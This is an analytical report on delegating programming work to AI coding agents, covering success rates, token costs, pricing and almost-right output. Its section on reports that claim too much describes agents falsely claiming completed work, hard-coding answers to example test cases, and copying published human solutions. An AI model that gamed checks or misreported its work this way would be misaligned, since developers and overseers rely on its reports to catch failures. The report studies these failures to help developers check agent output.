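*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of developers trying to work out which tasks a tool can complete. In it, a team at the research company Answer.AI describes giving 20 tasks to Devin, Cognition's coding agent. The first was to copy data from a Notion database into Google Sheets, which Devin did with only a few minutes of human attention. Encouraged, the team gave it more work, but it succeeded on only three of the 20 tasks.

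| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team couldn't find a pattern that predicted when Devin would succeed, even among tasks that resembled the early ones. All three successes came from the 11 tasks that didn't involve existing code, but chance alone would produce that result about 14% of the time. A sample of 20 tasks with three successes is too small to reveal any but the most obvious pattern. The team did notice that Devin struggled with nbdev, which the company relies on to develop software in notebooks, even though it had the documentation.

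The failures also took a long time to recognize. Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service didn't support. One team member worked through its attempts at a database check for several hours, then gave up and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. Another, Johno Whitaker, concluded that Devin could only do tasks so small that he could finish them faster himself, and that it would probably fail at the larger ones that might save him time.

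An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI had a similar start with Devin, which fully completed only the simplest of ten tasks and partly completed another (*Testing Devin*, 2024). The company kept its subscription, and four months later he had found a more productive way to use Devin (*Thoughts on Devin after four months*, 2025). He expected it to do 30% to 50% of the work, and advised splitting a large function into smaller ones that it could test separately. If an agent reliably did that much of the two-hour example and nothing had to be undone, the developer would save between 1 and 25 minutes. Devin may also have improved over those months, so his experience may not explain all of the change.

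These accounts describe agents from 2024 and early 2025, and current agents complete far more tasks. They are still useful records of how developers learn, because they include failures that a company's own case studies might leave out.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude, the company's own product, in about 60% of their work. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring, and many had started with simple tasks before trusting Claude with harder ones. Choosing tasks that are easy to check makes sense even when a developer can't predict whether the tool will succeed, because mistakes are easier to catch before they do harm.

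In February 2026, Anthropic reported how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from routine approval to watching for trouble. But these figures compare different people, and those who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may have had more suitable work from the start.

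Anthropic sells Claude and benefits when customers see delegation as normal and increasing. Its employees know the product unusually well and can ask the people who built it for help. The survey relies on employees' own estimates. Neither the share of work they delegate nor the share of sessions without approval measures how often the agent succeeded.

Experience with software matters as well as experience with the tool. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* describes an agent that blamed a failed build on incorrect processor settings. The developer using it recognized the real cause, a folder of libraries built for a different type of processor, because she had seen the problem many times before. The paper also suggests that teams keep a "go-wrong" log of the trouble AI code causes and discuss it weekly. To estimate success rates, teams would need to log successes too, because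 ten failed documentation tasks would be a high failure rate out of 12 attempts but a low one out of 200.

Developers who delegate nearly everything may lose some of the skill they need to judge the results. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who delegates more when the AI does better than they do, and whose skill grows with practice and fades without it. The model has two stable outcomes, one with high skill and no delegation and one with complete delegation and no skill. With the paper's standard settings, a person who starts out as skilled as the AI ends up delegating nothing if they initially delegate less than a third of their tasks, and everything if they initially delegate more. A better AI makes complete delegation more likely. The model isn't fitted to data on real people, so the one-third figure is only illustrative. Its skill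 variable measures how well people do the work themselves, and reviewing code may preserve some of that skill.

### What a new model makes obsolete

What a developer learns about an agent is partly specific to the model it runs on. An update can make the model worse at some tasks, although Gans assumes this never happens and that everything the user already delegates therefore remains safe. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines how to update an AI without upsetting users' expectations. Bansal and colleagues report from related experiments that an update can make the AI more accurate but the human-AI team worse. They measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right.

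Suppose a developer has 100 tasks like the two-hour example and knows which 60 the old model can complete. A new model can complete 70, but these include only 50 of the original 60. The table compares the total working time, with the agent's bill converted to time and included.

| Model and choice of tasks | Successes | Failures | Total for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, the 60 tasks it can complete | 60 | 0 | 115 hours |
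| New model, the same 60 tasks | 50 | 10 | 137.5 hours |
| New model, the 70 tasks it can complete | 70 | 0 | 101 hours |

This developer loses 22.5 hours with the better model before learning where it has changed. Compatibility here is 83%, and the loss would be smaller with fewer new failures. If the new model could still complete all 60 original tasks, the developer would lose no time by keeping the old choices, but would miss the ten extra tasks.

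Models also change faster than a developer can build a careful record. The 640 attempts in the earlier count would take about a year. At the rate that Malo and colleagues calculated, the 50% time horizon of leading agents would double almost three times in that period. The oldest results would come from a much weaker agent, so combining them with recent ones would make the estimates too pessimistic.

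Records of failure usually become outdated sooner than records of success, because most updates add more abilities than they remove. When a new model arrives, a developer can learn most by retrying tasks that were slightly too hard for the old one, along with a few familiar tasks to check for new failures. Working habits developed for the old model also need rechecking. Splitting a function into four parts may have helped a weaker agent finish it, but the three extra briefings take 30 minutes in the two-hour example, and a stronger model may not need them.

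## What attempts cost in money, and why the bill is hard to foresee

The break-even rule treats the agent's bill as known in advance. The two-hour example set it at five minutes of the developer's pay, or $12.50 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. An attempt at an ordinary bug fix usually costs less. But developers learn the actual cost only when the attempt ends. A second attempt at the same task can easily cost twice as much as the first, and tasks that agents fail tend to cost more than tasks they complete.

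### How the bill builds up

At every step the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, so the developer pays for the agent's early work again at each later step. If the first call contains L tokens and each call adds g tokens to the history, n calls send nL + gn(n − 1)/2 input tokens in total. Suppose an attempt starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and makes 50 calls, each adding 400 tokens of model output and 1,600 tokens of tool results. The attempt uses 2.95 million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens.

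Caching makes most of this reading cheap. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists four rates per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5: $4 for ordinary input, $20 for output, $5 for input stored in the cache for five minutes, and $0.20 for rereading that stored input. The table shows what the 50-call attempt would cost at the rates for three models.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
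|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the stored history | 2,842,000 | $0.85 | $0.57 | $0.57 |
| Storing new input | 108,000 | $0.41 | $0.54 | $1.08 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.30 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Total | | $1.56 | $1.51 | $2.45 |
| Total without caching | | $9.15 | $12.20 | $24.40 |

Even with caching, input makes up 73% of the Opus 5.5 bill. Real attempts follow the same pattern. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that reading the stored history was Sonnet 4.5's largest cost in every phase, from setup to the final checks. But the balance between input and output costs depends on the model's prices. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the spending for Kimi K3, a 2026 model. At prices like those, shortening the instructions saves little compared with getting the agent to finish in fewer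 steps.

The cost of an attempt grows faster than its number of calls. Doubling the calls from 50 to 100 would multiply the Opus 5.5 bill by 2.6, to $3.98. Text also costs more the earlier the agent adds it to the history. Under a rule given in *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), if a stretch of work lengthens the history by g tokens and n calls follow, those calls carry n × g extra input tokens. A 20,000-token test log adds $0.28 to the Opus 5.5 bill if it enters the history after the fifth of 50 calls, but $0.12 if it enters after the 45th.

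Pauses can be expensive too. If a test run just before the last call takes more than five minutes, the stored history expires. Storing it again costs about $0.51 more than reading it would have, which adds a third to the original bill.

### Thirty-fold and two-fold differences

Bai and colleagues had eight models from 2025 attempt each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times in the OpenHands harness. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and three versions of Claude Sonnet. One attempt at a task could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another. Yet the most expensive of a model's four attempts at a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

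Both figures are correct because 30 is the largest ratio in the data, while two is the average over all 500 tasks. If the most expensive attempt cost 1.9 times the cheapest on 499 tasks and 30 times on the last one, the average ratio would still be about two.

When Smékal repeated runs with the same task, description and settings, costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 in either direction. For an attempt that typically costs $1.51, about two-thirds of repeats would cost between $1.13 and $2.02, and the most expensive of four would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. Variation of that size would almost never produce a thirty-fold gap, so the extreme cases probably come from a few tasks on which agents behave much less consistently. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive tasks also varied most from one attempt to the next.

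A spending limit protects against such runaway attempts. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of Maxio, lost $1,000 in one weekend. If costs vary as they did in Smékal's runs, a limit of twice a task's typical cost would interrupt only about 1% of attempts. But the typical cost of a new task is hard to know, because costs differ far more between tasks than between attempts at the same task. In the data from Bai and colleagues, the most expensive task used about seven million more tokens on average than the cheapest.

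### Higher spending and success

To test whether more expensive attempts succeed more often, Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts at a task by cost. The second-cheapest attempts succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but the two most expensive showed no further improvement. The two most expensive also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, which suggests that the agent was often repeating work it had already done.

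This comparison is between attempts at the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the result. It doesn't show that a tighter limit would improve results, because an agent that gets stuck both spends more and is more likely to fail, and cutting it off would save money but not fix the bug.

All eight models solved 230 of the tasks, and all eight failed another 100. They generally used more tokens on the 100 they failed. The increase was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably detect when they can't solve a task, and so keep searching and retrying.

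The choice of model affected the bill even when the result was the same. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on average, and a gap remained on the tasks that every model solved. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. A low price per token can therefore be misleading if the model uses many more tokens.

### Forecasting the bill before the attempt

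SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each fix would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with the number of tokens that agents used, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.32. This measure is 1 if two rankings put every pair of tasks in the same order, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour, and 11% of the tasks expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average under-15-minute task.

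The models' own forecasts were no better. Each model could explore the repository and run its tests, but it had to estimate how many tokens it would need to fix the bug, without fixing it. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between tasks. All the models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. As with forecasts of success, recalibration could correct the underestimates but could not make the models better at predicting which tasks would use more tokens.

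Asking for the forecast also costs money. It added less than 6% to the task's cost with GPT-5.2 and 32% with Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the attempt, so a developer would have done better to let the agent try.

### How the description of a task changes the bill

Smékal kept the model fixed and varied the instructions. Kimi K3 attempted five SWE-bench Verified tasks, each described in twelve ways, at three levels of thinking effort. It ran every combination 15 times, for a total of 2,700 attempts. The fullest ordinary description had eight sections, including requirements, unusual cases and worked examples of the desired behaviour.

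Reducing this to a short prose account of what the user needed raised average spending by 29.7% and the number of steps to a successful fix by 16.4%. The solve rate hardly changed, falling by an estimated 1.9 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 7.4 to a rise of 3.6. But the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so they are a poor test of whether a vague description causes failures.

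The increase in spending is also uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%, and a 95% interval would include no increase. On individual tasks, the increase ranged from 13% to 115%. One of the twelve descriptions gave the agent the solution, and attempts using it were by far the cheapest. Among the other eleven, concrete information seems to have mattered more than a tidy format, because attempts given the raw output of a failing test were the cheapest on four of the five tasks at low thinking effort. The effort setting made a larger difference. Average spending per attempt rose from $0.12 at the lowest level to $0.56 at the highest.

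Developers have little reason to write longer instructions just to save tokens. A 29.7% increase on the $1.51 attempt is $0.45, the cost of about 11 seconds of a developer's time at $150 an hour. A fuller description is worth writing only if it leads to a better result.

### What a trial run can predict

A cheap run of the new task makes the cost forecast much more accurate. Smékal used four of the tasks to estimate the relative cost of each combination of description and thinking effort, then ran the fifth once with the full description at low effort to see whether it was generally cheap or expensive. This run cost $0.11 on average and reduced the typical error in predicting the task's cost under the other settings from 161% to 36%. Ten trial runs, which cost $1.13, reduced it only to 25%.

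Suppose a low-effort trial of a new task costs $0.20, and highest-effort attempts at earlier tasks cost 4.8 times as much as low-effort ones. The developer would predict that a highest-effort attempt at the new task will cost $0.96. Smékal's results imply that the developer would need to set aside 1.9 times that prediction, or $1.82, to cover the actual cost 90% of the time.

Smékal didn't test whether the trial also predicts success, and the five tasks couldn't have shown much because the agent nearly always solved them. Bai and colleagues found lower accuracy on tasks that used more tokens, but many expensive tasks still succeed, so a high cost is at most a weak warning of failure. A developer can learn more from whether the trial succeeded than from what it cost, because repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way. But someone or something has to check the change to find that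 out, and by then the trial amounts to a first attempt at the task.

### Updating the forecast during the attempt

Ouyang and colleagues revise the forecast as the agent works. They trained their program, TokenCast, on 11,712 recorded attempts by six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four sets of tasks. Only one set involved programming. TokenCast uses evidence such as the length of the last input, the items left in the agent's plan and the number of calls without progress, and it makes no extra calls to a language model.

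Before an attempt started, TokenCast was on average 2.2% less accurate than the best competing method. Once some calls had finished, its error in predicting the remaining tokens was 27.8% lower than the best competitor's. TokenCast's average error for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified fell from 144,000 tokens before the start to 80,000 during the attempt, partly because fewer tokens remain to predict as an attempt goes on.

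An attempt's cost therefore becomes easier to predict while the agent works, but monitors can hardly predict early on whether it will succeed, which limits what a developer can do with a cost warning. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 GPT-5.4 attempts, using cost forecasts to decide when to stop. This used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed limit, and just as many attempts ran to their recorded end. But they didn't measure how many of those attempts had solved the task, so the saving per success is unknown. If the developer plans to start again after stopping, replays by Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that letting the attempt continue is usually cheaper and more successful.

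### The cost of one success

Suppose every attempt at a task costs c and has the same chance p of success. A developer who retries until the agent succeeds pays for one attempt, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start. The expected total E satisfies

E = c + (1 − p)E,

which gives E = c/p. At $1.51 per attempt and a 0.5 chance of success, one success costs $3.02 on average. *Cost-of-Pass* uses this ratio to compare models on individual problems. It requires the attempts to be independent, and the cost is infinite if the model has no chance.

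Dividing the average cost per attempt, c, by the average solve rate, p, also gives the cost per completed task for a collection of tasks, provided the agent attempts each one once. A hundred attempts cost 100c and produce about 100p successes. This holds even if the failures cluster on certain tasks, but c has to include the failed attempts. If a success costs $1, a failure costs $2 and half the attempts succeed, the cost per success is $3. Dividing only the cost of a successful attempt by the solve rate would give $2.

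The ratio is the wrong estimate of the cost of finishing every task. In the earlier mixture, the agent had a 0.9 chance of solving half the tasks and a 0.1 chance of solving the other half. Retrying until success would cost an average of $1.68 for an easy task and $15.10 for a hard one. The overall average is $8.39, almost three times the $3.02 calculated from the average solve rate.

The difference can be just as large in real data. The small model in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks and succeeded in 200 of the 1,024 attempts, an average of 5.1 attempts per success. But it never solved 83 of the tasks. A developer who allowed up to eight attempts per task, stopping at the first success, would have used 664 attempts on those 83 and completed the other 45. Even if the model had solved each of the 45 on its first attempt, the developer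 would have needed an average of 15.8 attempts per completed task.

After a first failure, a second attempt succeeds only 9% to 15% of the time, given an average solve rate of 50% and the clustering that Srinivasan and colleagues measured. At $1.51 per attempt, each additional success therefore costs roughly $10 to $17. That is less than seven minutes of pay at $150 an hour, so the agent's bill alone is seldom a reason not to retry. The time spent reviewing the results usually costs more.

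### Who pays for failed attempts

A flat subscription puts much of the risk on the provider. The customer pays the same fee whether an agent takes 20 steps or 200, at least until a usage limit applies. GitHub Copilot used to charge per request, which had a similar effect. GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that the company had absorbed much of the growing expense.

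GitHub therefore moved Copilot to token-based credits on 1 June 2026, a change it had announced on 27 April (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). The monthly fees stayed the same. The business plan costs $19 per user and now includes $19 of credits, which would pay for about 12 of the $1.51 attempts if Copilot charges the same rates. If half of them fail, the customer has paid for six failures. Companies can share unused credits among their staff and set spending limits, but users who run out no longer fall back to a cheaper model.

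Under token billing, the customer pays for failures and for unusually long attempts. Anthropic charges the same token prices whether the agent's change is right or wrong, although it waives its fee for a web search that returns an error. Price cuts make failures cheaper, but the customer still pays for them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model's input and output tokens each cost 20% less than those of Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50 per million. The cut reduces the bill for the 50-call attempt from $3.06 to $2.45.

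Charging only for successes would shift the risk back to the provider, who would need to charge at least c/p, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At $1.51 per attempt, a provider that charged $5 per success would make $0.99 per attempt if half succeeded. But customers who could recognize hard tasks might do the easy ones another way and send only the rest. If those had a 0.1 chance of success, the provider would lose $1.01 per attempt and would have to raise its price to $15.10 to break even. The two sides would also have to agree on a test of success, and either could exploit a poor one. Bai and colleagues expect charging by use to remain the most practical arrangement until forecasts improve.

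Fortune (2026) reported in May that Uber had used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months, after ranking its teams on an internal leaderboard by how much they used AI. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rising use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Reaching that limit would take about 45 of the $1.51 attempts every working day, so the heaviest users were probably running much longer attempts or several agents at once.

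Other firms had similar trouble. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites Ramp research that found the businesses using AI most heavily spend around $7,500 per employee each month. None of these reports separates the cost of failed and successful attempts, so the overruns may reflect heavy use more than wasted work. Uber's technology chief told Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, that the company had reduced its cost per token by August. Its cost per completed task also depends on how many tokens its agents use and how often they succeed, so that cost may not have fallen.

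## The working time lost to output that is almost right

The 50-call attempt cost $1.51, about what a developer earns in 36 seconds at $150 an hour. A failed attempt usually wastes working time worth far more than that, and the amount depends on how it fails. A developer can discard an obvious failure, such as code that doesn't run, almost at once. A nearly right change does most of what the developer asked, so someone has to understand it before repairing it. A missed failure looks right, passes review and causes trouble later.

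### What each kind of failure costs

The table applies these outcomes to the earlier two-hour example, in which the briefing, a full review and the agent's bill come to 35 minutes. The repair times are illustrative.

| Result of the attempt | What the developer does | Total time | Compared with 120 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Reviews and merges the change | 35 minutes | 85 saved |
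| Nearly right, and repairable | Reviews the change and repairs it in 40 minutes | 75 minutes | 45 saved |
| Obvious failure | Discards the change after two minutes and does the work by hand | 137 minutes | 17 lost |
| Nearly right, but not repairable | Reviews the change, tries to repair it for an hour, then does the work by hand | 215 minutes | 95 lost |
| Missed failure | Reviews and merges the change, then loses a working day to the fault | 515 minutes | 395 lost |

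A nearly right change can therefore save time or waste much more of it than an obvious failure, and the developer may not find out which until well into the repair. It makes sense to continue only if finishing the repair would take less time than doing the work by hand, because the time already spent can't be recovered. But the remaining repair time is hard to estimate when the code looks almost finished. One example is the Answer.AI team member who spent several hours on Devin's attempts, then wrote the feature in 90 minutes.

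The break-even rule gave a probability of 0.37 on the assumption that the developer redoes every failed task. If instead half of all failures need only 40 minutes of repair, and the developer recognizes the other half at review and starts again, the break-even probability falls to 0.03. It rises to 0.23 if the developer spends an hour trying to repair each of the unrepairable changes before giving up. If one failure in ten also passes review undetected, leaving four in ten that waste an hour, it rises to 0.39. Repairable failures therefore make delegation much more attractive only if the developer quickly abandons the changes that can't be repaired and misses very few failures at review.

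### Changes that pass the tests but need more work

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, measured how often agents produce nearly right changes. Its 18 tasks came from two projects in METR's first developer trial, with 15 from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python tool for testing software. The tasks had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them in a basic harness, without seeing the tests that accompanied the human solutions.

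The agent's changes passed all of those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand, one per task, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The table shows the share of changes with each fault.

| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
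| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these faults. Four passing changes are too few to compare the columns closely, but passing the tests didn't seem to make the other faults much rarer. The tests couldn't have caught most of those faults. For example, one stdlib task was to add a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The 26 human-written tests ran the function on ten kinds of input, which can't show whether the agent documented it.

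METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an AI-written change mergeable, and 26 minutes if the change had passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the 78 minutes the average task took by hand. The two estimates imply that the failed changes would need about 48 minutes, so repairing even those looks quicker than starting again.

If developers had repaired every change, they would have saved an average of 36 minutes per task before briefing, review and the agent's bill. In the two-hour example, those add up to the equivalent of 35 minutes, which would use up almost all of the saving. METR calls the repair estimates very rough, and its staff had the human solution for comparison when they made them. A developer has no such solution and must first find out what is wrong. Ten minutes of diagnosis per task would turn the small gain into a loss. This is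 consistent with the slowdown in METR's trial, where developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

Some of these faults are easy to fix. A developer can tell the agent that it forgot the documentation and let it try again, which the study didn't allow. Stdlib and Hypothesis are also mature projects with strict standards, and a developer writing a script for personal use could have accepted some of the same changes.

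### What maintainers would merge

METR's staff aren't the maintainers of those projects, so their judgments may have differed from a real review. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx (which builds documentation) and pytest (which runs tests). GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes as attempts at 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub without knowing who or what had written each one.

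Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with earlier decisions by their own project. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR expressed every score as a share of that 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the share of tasks with a mergeable change was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share with a change that passed the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The result was similar when METR also counted changes that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so quibbles can't explain most of the gap.

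Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke code elsewhere. Some changes passed the tests without properly fixing the reported problem. The kinds of fault also varied by model. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in that respect.

The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A developer's chance of success may therefore depend a good deal on who reviews the work. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each in the study, so the differences could reflect the projects or the individual maintainers.

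The length of task an agent can complete also depends on how success is judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes when judged by automatic tests and about eight minutes when judged by maintainers' decisions. METR is confident in the gap between the two horizons but less so in their exact values, because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

The agents in the study had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their changes after review, so the study doesn't show that agents can't produce mergeable work. METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a new change. The human fixes averaged only about 17 lines, so the results may not apply to larger jobs.

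How useful such an agent is to a developer depends on whether changes that pass the tests but fall short of the project's standards can be repaired or have to be redone. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks like the two-hour example, and half of those changes are mergeable. If every passing change is counted as a success, the average time per task is 89 minutes. The average rises to 101 minutes if the developer can repair each unmergeable change in 40 minutes, and to 129.5 minutes if the developer has to redo them, which is slower than working by hand.

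### Newer models

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so evidence on later models comes from benchmarks with expert criteria, such as sudo L7. One sudo L7 case shows that a current agent can produce a lot of working code that nobody should merge.

In that case, the user of a charitable giving app asked for a way to split donations between several organizations. Heiner and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and that all 267 tests and four browser tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and the agent had come across the relevant code while working. Merging the change would have left the company with two systems for the same feature. Tests of the new system could not have revealed this, but a developer who knew the app could have rejected the change in a minute.

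Benchmark designers have started to look for this kind of fault. FrontierCode scores a change zero if it misses any requirement the maintainers consider essential. According to Heiner and colleagues, the version Cognition released in October 2026 puts more weight on unstated requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code.

### How developers describe the problem

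Almost-right output was the most common complaint about AI in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow (2025) asked respondents which problems or frustrations they had encountered when using AI tools, and they could choose any number of answers. Of the 31,476 who replied, 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" and 45.2% chose "Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming". It was hard for 16.3% to understand how or why the code worked, and only 4% had encountered no problems.

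The 66% probably understates how common the experience was among regular users, because 23.5% of respondents said they didn't use AI tools regularly. If none of those people chose the almost-right answer, 86% of the others did. But the question doesn't measure how much time developers lost. Someone who got one almost-right solution all year counts the same as someone who gets them daily, and the answer that debugging is more time-consuming doesn't specify a comparison.

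Many developers protect themselves by limiting when they trust AI output. In Stack Overflow (2026), 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust the output from AI tools or agents in their own workflow, and 48.0% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A further 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, 16.3% for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 6.6% for important decisions too. Another 12.3% distrusted it for most tasks, and 0.5% were not sure or did not use AI.

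Stack Overflow adds up the four favourable answers and reports that the share with some trust in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026, but the two surveys offered different answer choices. The 2025 survey asked about accuracy, with choices from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". A developer who trusts only what they can check might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and been counted as trusting in 2026 without changing their mind.

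The tasks developers give to AI are consistent with their answers about verification. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Developers can spot mistakes in nearly right output fastest in code they know, and a missed mistake does the most damage in a live system. AI still may not save time in familiar code, because developers also work fastest by hand there. That may be why AI slowed the developers in METR's trial most on familiar tasks.

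Neither survey represents all developers. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the questionnaire. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), another survey, by the research firm Coleman Parkes, found that agents had sped up the writing of code but moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. That survey has a more direct conflict of interest, because Undo, which commissioned it, sells AI tools for finding the causes of software faults.

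### Reports that claim too much

An agent usually ends by summarizing what it did, and a developer may use that summary to decide how carefully to review the change. If the summary wrongly claims success, the developer may miss a failure that a more careful review would have caught.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, checked agents' final reports against the records of their work. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to build or improve AI agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers. The models could test their work on a few example cases, but the researchers scored it on hidden cases that covered more of the written requirement.

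In the tasks that involved building an agent from scratch, 6 of 42 final reports claimed completions that the record contradicted, as did 3 of 19 reports on improving an agent's score. All nine said the work was complete, and the researchers found no contradiction in any report that admitted partial failure. Admissions of failure therefore seem more reliable than claims of success, though nine false reports are a small sample.

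An agent can also report its results truthfully when its change doesn't work. Eleven attempts at building an agent ended with scores of at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A developer who relied on a truthful report of the example score would still accept a failure. One of the eleven had the answers to its two example cases written into the code.

Reading the code might not have revealed which agents would fail. Wang and colleagues had a model grade the source code of every newly built agent without running it. Excluding the weakest builder's agents, those that scored zero on the hidden cases received an average code grade of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the rest. A human expert might have noticed more, but running the software was a much better test. In 58% of the hidden trials, the new agent broke a basic requirement, nearly always by stopping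 with an error or running out of time, so a developer who tried it on one fresh case would often have seen an obvious failure.

Failures were harder to notice when models added features to an existing product. Models delivered a change in 33 of these attempts, and 28 of the changes left some of the new features missing, unused or incomplete. In 13 cases, the modified product reported results that contradicted its own records. One change to OpenWiki, a documentation tool, met every basic requirement but left four of the five required kinds of output empty on every hidden case, and the tool still reported its run as complete.

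Telling the agent to write extra cases and test its work end to end helped only a little. On the translation task, it raised the average score from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between attempts. On a task that involved converting documents into slides, the average barely changed.

Accurate reporting counts for a lot in sudo L7. Of its 90 criteria on truthful reporting, 66 can fail an attempt by themselves, and they appear in 48 of the 60 tasks. In the faulty-dataset case described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 failed by claiming too much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 described the one bug it had fixed, added checks that exposed the remaining errors and explained what it couldn't fix without the actual data, so a developer reading its report would know where to continue.

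Some agents also take shortcuts that make a result look better than it is. In several attempts at the 18 tasks from stdlib and Hypothesis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those attempts from its results. A developer's own task has no published solution to copy, but an agent can still fake a result, like the agent that wrote its example answers into the code.

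Even if an agent rarely fakes results, the chance of receiving a fake rises with the number of tasks. If an agent faked 1% of its results, a developer who delegated 20 tasks would have an 18% chance of receiving at least one fake. At 5%, the chance would be 64%.

### Large rewrites with cheap checks

Much larger tasks can be worth delegating when a program can check the result. For example, when an agent translates working software into another programming language, a program can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the output. In the two-hour example, trustworthy tests made a retry worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.05.

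Suppose an agent translates a 500,000-line program into Rust in two weeks, with one engineer supervising. Tests that run the program from outside can check the new version without being rewritten. Tests that call the program's internal functions are less useful, because the agent has to translate them too and could make the same mistake in the test and the code.

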